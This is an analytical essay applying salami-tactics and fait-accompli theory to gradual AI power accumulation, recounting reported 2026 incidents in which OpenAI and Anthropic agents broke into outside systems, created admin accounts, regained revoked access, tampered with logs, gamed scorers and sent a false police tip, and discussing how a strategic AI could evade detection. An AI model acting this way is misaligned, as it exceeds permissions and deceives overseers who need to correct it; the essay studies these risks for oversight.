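China has advanced in the South China Sea with more construction and less shooting. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to detain Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles off Luzon, the main Philippine island. Chinese government ships intervened, and a two-month standoff followed. The Chinese ships stayed after the Philippine vessels left, and China has controlled access to the lagoon since. The Philippines took its case to an international tribunal, which ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling.

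Meanwhile, China had turned to the Spratly Islands, farther south. Between late 2013 and 2015 it dredged sand onto seven reefs it already occupied, creating about 3,200 acres of land, and built runways on three of them. Altman asks whether this was coercion or a fait accompli. Fait accompli fits better, because China made no demand that anyone could refuse. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, the incoming US Secretary of State, told senators that the building had to stop and that China would lose access to the islands. By then most of the dredging was over. The United States did not carry out the threat, which would have required it to start a confrontation.

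The steps since then have been partly administrative. In November 2024, China declared baselines around Scarborough Shoal, the lines from which a state measures its territorial waters. In September 2025 it announced a nature reserve there, though it had not built on the shoal by then. In August 2025, two Chinese government ships had collided nearby while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel. Thirteen years after the standoff, China still had to keep ships at the shoal to hold what it had gained.

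The National Interest argued that China's small gains at Scarborough Shoal and in the Paracel Islands, which Vietnam also claims, were positioning it to dominate the whole region. China's position is much stronger than in 2012, but the places and waters it has gained have not given it control of the governments that dispute them. The Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Taiwan still hold outposts in the Spratlys, and the Philippines has responded to the pressure by moving closer to the United States.

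### What the successes leave out

Maass says he chose the Florida and Russian cases because they closely fit his theory. That is a reasonable way to illustrate how a mechanism works, but it can't show how reliable the mechanism is, because the expander in each case got much of what it wanted. Testing reliability would also require cases in which expanders faced similar conditions and failed.

Counts of land grabs omit cases in which a government considered a seizure, expected resistance and dropped the idea. Suppose that expanders have 100 opportunities to seize land, and that defenders would accept the loss in 40 and resist successfully in 60. If the expanders recognize 50 of those 60 and leave them alone, they will make 50 attempts and succeed in 40, a success rate of 80 percent. If they tried all 100, they would succeed only 40 percent of the time. The historical success rate therefore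 depends partly on how well governments judge their neighbors, and an AI could expect similar results only if it was equally good at judging when people would respond.

The smallest successes can also go unrecorded. Russia gained land each time its troops moved a fence in Georgia, but a count of land grabs would probably not list every move. Missing failures make the method look more reliable than it is, and missing successes have the opposite effect, so it isn't clear which way the overall record is biased.

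Many seizures of territory do not seem to belong to any larger plan, so even a complete list of them would not be a list of campaigns. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, does describe North Korea's recurring small attacks as a deliberate effort to wear down an alliance's threats. But Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the value of the land explains few of the attempts to seize territory since 1945. They argue that actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and trace many attempts to officers' career incentives, which a single seizure can satisfy.

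States' ambitions also tend to be limited. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, mapped territorial disputes between 1947 and 2000 and found that the size of a claim was only weakly related to the two sides' relative power and did not change even when that power shifted dramatically. Smaller claims were more likely to win some concession. They explain this with a model in which some states really do want only a little. A defender that gives up an island is therefore often right to expect no further demands. An AI with open-ended goals could exploit that expectation for a while, but cases in which a state wanted only one island are poor evidence of how defenders respond to a tenth demand.

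Defenders also mostly gave up things they could spare. Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an unclear border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Colas adds that most seizures since 1990 took place where the defender had no garrison. Maass thinks Spanish Florida is a better analogy for today's flashpoints than Cold War Berlin, because the interests at stake are peripheral.

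This limits what the record can show about control. Spain still governed itself after it lost Florida, as Ukraine did after it lost Crimea. The Hungarian Communists did take over a whole state, but they did so from within, under Soviet occupation. For an AI, the equivalent of an ungarrisoned island might be read access to an old database or a larger computing budget. The historical record makes it plausible that a company would let an AI gain such things. It is much weaker evidence that the company would also give up its ability to shut the system down, which it has far more reason to defend.

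## What small steps by an AI would look like, and how people have responded so far

An AI system's first gains would probably look like things it ordinarily needs for its work. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software with little supervision, needs computing time, accounts and some freedom to make decisions, and gaining any of these could be a small step toward power. People may grant them, or the system may take them without permission.

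| Gain | How people might grant it | How a system might take it | Effect on a later contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | A larger budget for a project | Running jobs outside the assigned task | More copies and more attempts |
| Access and permissions | An administrator account | Using a password found online | More places to act from |
| Delegated decisions | Authority to approve code or grade other AI systems | Deciding matters outside the task | People see fewer of the choices |
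| Money | A purchasing budget | Spending from someone else's account | Means to buy other gains |
| Trust | Lighter review after a good record | Building a good record on false reports | People check fewer steps |
| Reliance | Departments reorganize their work around the system | Making a replacement harder to install | Removal costs more |

In Maass's game, access that people cannot fully trace lowers v, the chance that retaliation reverses a step. Reliance on the AI raises r, what people lose by retaliating. Trust has its effect before people decide whether to retaliate, because a team that has stopped checking an agent's reports won't learn that there is anything to respond to.

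Gains are faits accomplis only if a system takes them without permission, but being given permission might often suit a misaligned system better. People don't retaliate against a permission they have just given, and a company can't easily revoke one if it no longer employs the people who used to do the work. But whoever gave a permission at least knows it exists, whereas an account that a system created secretly can't be closed until someone finds it.

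In many real cases, an AI's access is neither clearly granted nor clearly seized. OpenAI gave its agents a shared password for installing software packages, and the agents used it to leave one another messages, which required no break-in. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and made a payment from it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning first raised the question of permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned" because the wallet was public. A password on a public web page resembles the unclear borders and awkwardly placed islands in Altman's data, since its owner has neither agreed to its use nor protected it.

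Some small steps exploit people's trust. Anthropic has collected case studies of models that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or steered a human coworker. The independent evaluator METR keeps a wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of its 44 cases, 25 involved both going beyond the task and some form of deception.

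### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best documented series of unauthorized gains began inside OpenAI in May 2026 and led to an attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI traces it to an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task because it needed online files and had no internet access. The agent tried to break into Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages, and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

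On June 26 agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using the service as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until their own activity overloaded the service and it went down. This time the investigators discovered that agents had administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

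The next day, agents set up a new message board and again reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not know that its agents were carrying out the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

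The decision of June 27 resembles the one that Maass's defender faces. Stopping the evaluation had an immediate downside, and the staff had not yet seen any sign of harm to anyone outside or found the administrator takeover. The outage made them look again, which suggests that their response depended heavily on visible disruption. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

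Reversing the gains took more work than halting the run would have. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them, without anyone's permission, to regain administrator rights.

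None of this seems to have served a long-term plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

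The agents also did little to stay below the threshold at which people would respond. They crashed the service they depended on, which an AI expanding carefully would have avoided. Some falsified parts of their own records, but wherever METR saw them reason about this, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

METR's evidence is limited because its team spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at the week from July 7 to July 13, and could not run the model behind most of the activity. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. Commenters on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to redact the text. METR had already stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except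 where the report noted it.

### Breaches that surfaced months later

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began. Other incidents took far longer to surface.

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first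 saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 of those days. With a 54-day delay, a system that took one such step a week would have taken eight before its developer learned of the first.

The October disclosures followed a similar pattern. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It had discovered or disclosed most of the cases only months after they happened. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an unreleased model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model looking up public data accessed and changed an organization's internal systems.

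The hospital case also shows how tolerance can become a precedent. An AI grader scored the model's research and marked some of the responses correct despite the intrusion. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, on the likely consequence in training: a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, which makes similar cheating more likely. Besides changing what the defender will put up with, as in Schelling's example, an unopposed trespass in training may change the system that committed it.

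Anthropic's delays were just as long. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

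Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes smaller acts on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and worked around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and these acts much less severe than the four earlier incidents. One of them was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

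| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September |
| OpenAI model spends from a stranger's wallet | June 26 | September | October |
| Claude gains access to an outside system | January | August | September 9 |
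| Claude sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | October |

Outsiders sometimes reported incidents before the AI company did. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

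Delays in disclosure may be getting shorter. The latest of OpenAI's 19 cases dates from October 6, when an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI had disclosed the case by October 16. One quick disclosure is weak evidence of a trend, though it came after the company had extended its monitoring. The case also involves a sensitive delegated decision, since developers use such graders to judge other models.

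One discovery also tended to lead to others. The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but was found after it, in a retrospective review. Anthropic's fourth incident led the company to search hundreds of millions more transcripts.

### What the responses took away

Companies responded mainly by limiting opportunities for models to take such steps. OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation activity. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also built a program, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person.

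OpenAI took stronger action against the unreleased model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. By July 25 it had completely stopped training and using that model and others derived from it, and it moved the copies into restricted storage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that had also taken part, stayed on sale. By October OpenAI had a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, from the same family as the model whose agents regained administrator rights on July 19.

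There were reasons to keep the products running. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to commercial versions, and the company maintains that those safeguards would have flagged the attack. Direct harm was also limited in most of the cases. Withdrawing a widely used product over conduct in a test would have been expensive, and the company thought it could prevent the same loss at a lower cost.

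Partial responses still deter an expander, but they let it go further. In the earlier example, an expander that risked losing everything would stop at 49 slices, while one that risked losing only half of what it had accumulated would continue to 98. The unreleased research model faced nearly total loss, whereas the commercial models lost some opportunities but stayed on the market.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi complained that people have "become numb" to misaligned behavior and respond only when it causes a practical problem for a planned use. The companies' conduct partly supports this. They responded even to incidents that had little practical effect, and published many of them, but they treated each as a fault to repair and seldom as a reason to withdraw a system.

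Governments reacted strongly once they knew. Australia's prime minister objected that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, but the limited scale of the breach did little to protect the company from a political reaction. Late discovery did, however, delay that reaction for months.

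California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (Axios, 2026).

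These measures affect the AI systems only through the changes companies make in response, but they may still shorten the delays, because a developer that expects a lawsuit over a late disclosure has more reason to look for incidents early. They could also discourage developers from looking for incidents they would then have to report. OpenAI's disclosure framework, announced on September 16 with six new cases, does not settle which effect will be stronger. In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own notes to disregard its usual constraints. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called the framework a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process remains internal and voluntary.

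### Steps that a search can miss

This record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many steps went unnoticed. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

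That is reassuring about serious incidents of the same type. It is a weaker test of the search, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and incidents it had not imagined might have looked different. For example, a scan for web addresses would not find an agent that had exaggerated its results to get lighter review.

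Investigators have to rely on AI reviewers because there is so much material to examine. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days and did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. METR had no specific evidence that either reviewer played down the conduct on purpose, but even an unintentionally mild summary can make a step seem too minor for a human to respond to. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the company's own investigation, which used the open-source model GLM 5.2 and so did not depend on the attackers' model to interpret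 the attack.

Gains that people grant to an AI are even harder to find this way, because they break no rule. The 2026 incidents were almost entirely things that systems took or did without permission. When a company gives an agent a larger budget, stops reading its reports, or lets the last employee who could do the agent's job leave, no monitoring tool raises an alert and nobody files an incident report.

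## How to tell deliberate accumulation from error and drift

Suppose a company discovers that its main AI agent has an administrator account and a large computing budget, and that nobody checks its reports any more. The agent may have acquired these advantages one at a time for a long-term purpose (strategy). It may have gained them without such a purpose, by overreaching on one task after another (error). Or managers may have granted the access and budget and stopped checking the reports because the agent was cheap and good at the work (drift).

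These explanations are hard to tell apart early on, partly because an AI using salami tactics would have reason to make its steps look like errors or conveniences. More than one can also be true at once, since a strategic AI might wait while people hand over influence for their own reasons.

### Losing influence without an opponent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a detailed account of drift. It first explains why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labor and thought to run, so they cannot neglect people for long. If AI takes over that work, the systems will no longer need people, even if no AI wants power.

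About 60 percent of US output goes to labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. People can direct production through their purchases mainly because they earn wages. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose business to firms that delegate more to AI, and workers who expect automation have less reason to learn the skills that would let them compete with it. People could grow richer for a while even as their share of economic decisions shrinks. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

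The cultural argument is that ideas have always needed people to carry them, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems that write, select and pass on material weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model.

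Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue depend on them less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Automating the police and army would also remove people who can refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state's efforts to correct an unhealthy economy can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state, which no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying for more automation.

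Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related contrast between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, usually caused by a superintelligent AI that directs every feedback loop toward its own objective. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less severe disruptions erode society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035, after years of deepfakes, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and institutions that people no longer trust cannot cope.

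In that scenario, damage accumulates, and nobody has to be in control at the end. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, goes further and assumes that AI agents with insatiable goals never appear. Bales still finds it plausible that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could worsen one another until they cause a catastrophe. Salami tactics by an AI fit neither side of Kasirzadeh's contrast well, because they would be gradual, like the accumulative path, but directed by one actor, like the decisive path.

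### Four tests

Strategy, error and drift lead to different predictions about what investigators would find if they looked beyond a single incident.

| Test | Strategy | Error | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do steps in separate domains fit one goal? | Yes, including steps that don't help with the assigned task | No, each step serves the task at hand | No, each step suits some person or firm |
| Does behavior change under observation? | Yes, it improves when people are watching | Usually little, unless training has rewarded looking good | Little, because people approve the changes openly |
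| Does the system hide its gains? | Yes, from people who could take them back | Sometimes, to get a task marked as complete | No, budgets and contracts record them |
| Does the system give up power when asked? | It resists, or complies while keeping something in reserve | Usually, unless the request obstructs its task | Yes, but the people who rely on it object |

Some results are much more informative than others. Suppose investigators begin by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a system is acting strategically rather than in error. They expect a strategic system to hide a given gain 80 percent of the time and an erring one to do so 20 percent of the time. Finding a hidden gain then raises their estimate to only about 17 percent. Now suppose they instead find steps in several departments that serve one purpose and none of the assigned tasks. If they expect this pattern in 60 percent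 of strategic systems but only 3 percent of erring ones, their estimate rises to about 51 percent. Finding no such pattern would lower it to about 2 percent, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out strategy.

Asking an AI to give up power has a similar weakness as a test. A patient, strategic AI would hand back a minor permission at once, because keeping it would not be worth the suspicion that refusing would raise. Investigators learn the most when they ask the AI to give up something it could not easily regain, but that is also when the test is most dangerous to run.

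### What researchers can measure now

Researchers can already measure how consistent an AI's mistakes are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0, when the error is all bias, to 1, when it is all variance.

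The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second result was noisier. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to stay switched on. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

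This is good evidence for the error account, but it concerns single answers and single runs, whereas a salami campaign consists of many decisions. Suppose that each of an agent's decisions leans toward extra access by 0.1 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In one decision, variance accounts for 99 percent of the expected squared error. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the lean adds up to 100 units, so bias² is 10,000 while variance is 1,000, and the variance share falls to 9 percent. An agent could therefore look erratic in every decision and still accumulate a lot of access, provided that it keeps what it gains. The lean need not be strategic, because training that rewards finished tasks could produce a habit of taking extra access.

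The study also used models from 2025 or earlier and tasks with known correct answers, where the researchers saw little mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that bias could dominate where that mismatch is large. Later models have kept to a narrow aim for much longer. In the four incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found that the models kept working on the assigned exercise except when they tried to abandon it.

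Anthropic found no sign that its systems pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence in those runs. The incidents therefore look like error on two of the four tests: whether the steps fit a wider goal and whether the system hides its gains. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

When investigators questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its attack, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. This was a change in what the model said, not in what it did, and its answers were also inconsistent in other ways. In a test of conduct, newer Claude models still took harmful actions in a simulated copy of the incident, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore cannot show how they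 would behave if they thought the consequences were real.

A model's own account of its beliefs is weak evidence of what it actually believed. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

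It is easier to detect that a model is hiding something than to work out why. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were only trying to get past a scorer, although METR found that they coordinated for days and tried to tamper with logs, which could suggest a long-term plan. The behavior in some of Anthropic's case studies is closer to strategy, because the models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. Still, a single episode in a staged setting doesn't show that a model would pursue the same goal across months of separate tasks.

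The closest evidence on whether a model would give up power comes from tests of whether it stops when it lacks permission. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the text contained clues that nobody had authorized the attack, whereas Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident when it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. These experiments don't show whether a model would return an account or a budget that it could use later.

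Outside checks have so far covered short periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. A month is long enough to find dangerous abilities or weak monitoring, but probably too short to reveal a slow campaign.

Detecting drift requires measuring people and institutions instead. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. Economists already publish labor's share of output, but most of the other measures would need new data. For individual users, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Sharma and colleagues. The taxonomy covers distorted beliefs, value judgments and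 actions, and treats reliance on AI and emotional attachment to it as factors that worsen these distortions. A company could start more simply by counting the jobs that no current employee could take back from an AI system.

### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. On this reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model feedback that reinforces the risk but none that would slow it down. The societies they describe slide toward disaster with little conflict, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have recently bargained and gone on strike for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who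 may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička expects such conflicts to send different countries down different paths. People who expect very powerful AI might even react strongly enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives, so forecasting disempowerment could help prevent it. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues ask directly why people would not notice and stop the process, and Kasirzadeh mentions thresholds beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain it, so the charge that they ignore opposition altogether is too strong. But the charge is partly right, because neither work explains how opposition would form or when it would win.

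The best reply is that people may resist and still lose. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because governments need cooperation and soldiers may refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens these sources of leverage. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it.

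Evidence from current disputes gives this reply some support. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of online reactions to low-quality AI content, describes users who cancel subscriptions, sign petitions and organize mass reporting, though it is uncertain how much effect they have. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that when people challenge institutions' AI systems, the institutions routinely deny harm, obscure who is responsible and resist audits, which often slows or blocks change. But these disputes are over particular products and decisions, and people might fight much harder over their livelihoods. Drift would succeed only if people lost their leverage faster than they became willing to use it, and nobody has shown which would happen first.

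Jedlička's criticism is weaker against the idea of a strategic AI. Maass's game already includes a defender who may retaliate, and salami tactics are a way to avoid retaliation. A strategic AI could slow down when public anger rose, or make a visible concession to calm it. In drift, nobody can make such adjustments for the whole process, although individual companies can make them for themselves. Jedlička accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest, or even trigger it to steer a society, and does not rule out takeover attempts independent of public debate.

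A strategic AI could control only its own conduct. Layoffs at one company or an accident with another developer's system might lead a government to restrict all advanced AI, including a system that had carefully stayed below every threshold. Jedlička notes that whom the public blames can matter more than what caused the harm. An AI therefore cannot eliminate the risk of backlash by being discreet, but backlash is also an unreliable defense because it may come late or affect the wrong systems.

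### Why the diagnosis changes the response

Deterrence requires an actor that understands a threat, cares about the consequences and can change course. A strategic AI might meet these conditions, depending on its goals. An AI that bypasses a restriction because it has misread its situation does not meet them, and threatening to shut it down would do little to correct the mistake. It may respond to clearer instructions, as Opus 4.7 did to clues about authorization, and a properly closed-off network will stop it whatever it believes. With drift, threatening the AI would be pointless, but fines and regulations could still deter the companies that delegate to it.

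Mistaking one cause for another can lead to the wrong response. A developer that mistakes strategy for error may correct the behavior it caught but not the goal behind it, so the system only becomes more careful not to get caught. If the developer mistakes error for strategy, it may withdraw a useful system when better isolation would have been enough. And a government that looks for a scheming AI when the cause is ordinary drift could clear every system it examines while control continues to pass to AI systems.

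Limits on dependence help in all three cases, so a company can adopt them before it knows which one it faces. It can make permissions expire unless someone renews them, keep staff who can do the work, and practice running without the system. These measures leave a strategic AI with less to accumulate and make it easier for the company to retaliate, which lowers r in Maass's game. They also limit the damage from a system that makes errors, and they slow drift directly.

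Limits on AI influence sacrifice value, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind others. A strategic AI would hardly need to attack these limits if the people who found them inconvenient were already asking for exceptions.

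## Political limits on states and the different limits on an AI

A government that expands by small steps has to keep the support of voters or fellow rulers, allies, officials and whoever controls its money. Many of these limits would not apply to an AI. But an AI has weaknesses that no state shares, because its developer can change it or switch it off, and it runs on chips and electricity that people supply.

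### Elections and changes of leader

Voters can remove a leader whose ventures abroad go badly, and the successor may abandon those ventures. Hyde and Saunders (2020) argue in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, a review of recent research, that every government starts with a default level of constraint from domestic audiences, usually higher in a democracy. Leaders can then increase or reduce that constraint. Autocrats therefore still face some accountability, even when voters cannot remove them. Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, removed him in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis.

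Elections don't always restrain expansion, either. Murauskaite, Quinn and Wilkenfeld's *Regime, Power, and the Use of Violence in Gray Zone International Crises* describes a theory that leaders of mature democracies sometimes seek easy victories abroad because they have few other quick ways to regain lost support. The study also examined the opening moves of crises between 1990 and 2015 (210 challenges and 210 responses). It found that firmly established states, whether very democratic or very autocratic, were more prone to violence, while "democracies in the making" were the most likely to use gray-zone methods.

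The autocracies with the least to fear from voters did not favor gray-zone methods, which is some evidence against the simple argument that an AI would favor them because it has no voters. The evidence is limited because the data include only episodes that at least one government perceived as a crisis, so steps too small to alarm any government would be missing.

For an AI, the nearest equivalent to losing an election is being replaced by a newer model, which gives it a reason to hurry. Unlike a defeated politician, who can run again or advise a successor, a retired model can influence what follows only if it has left something behind, such as the keys and code that OpenAI's agents found in storage in July 2026.

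### Audience costs

Audience costs are the domestic political damage that leaders suffer when they make a public threat and then back down. The idea comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment, both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down becomes more damaging as the public confrontation goes on.

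Suppose a leader would lose 3 by conceding an island and 5 by fighting for it. The leader will concede, and a rival who knows this can ignore any threat to fight. A public pledge to defend the island might raise the loss from conceding to 7. The leader would now lose less by fighting, so the rival has reason to believe the threat. The public's ability to punish a leader for backing down thus gives the leader an advantage abroad. An AI has no public to disappoint, so it could back down without this penalty, but it would also lack this way of making threats credible.

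It is unclear how much support leaders lose at home when they back down from a public threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for these audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders nearly always kept some flexibility instead of trapping themselves with a clear threat, and publics cared more about a policy's results than about whether a leader had been consistent. Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid situations in which they would incur these costs, so the costs could matter without appearing in the record. But this makes the theory hard to test with case histories.

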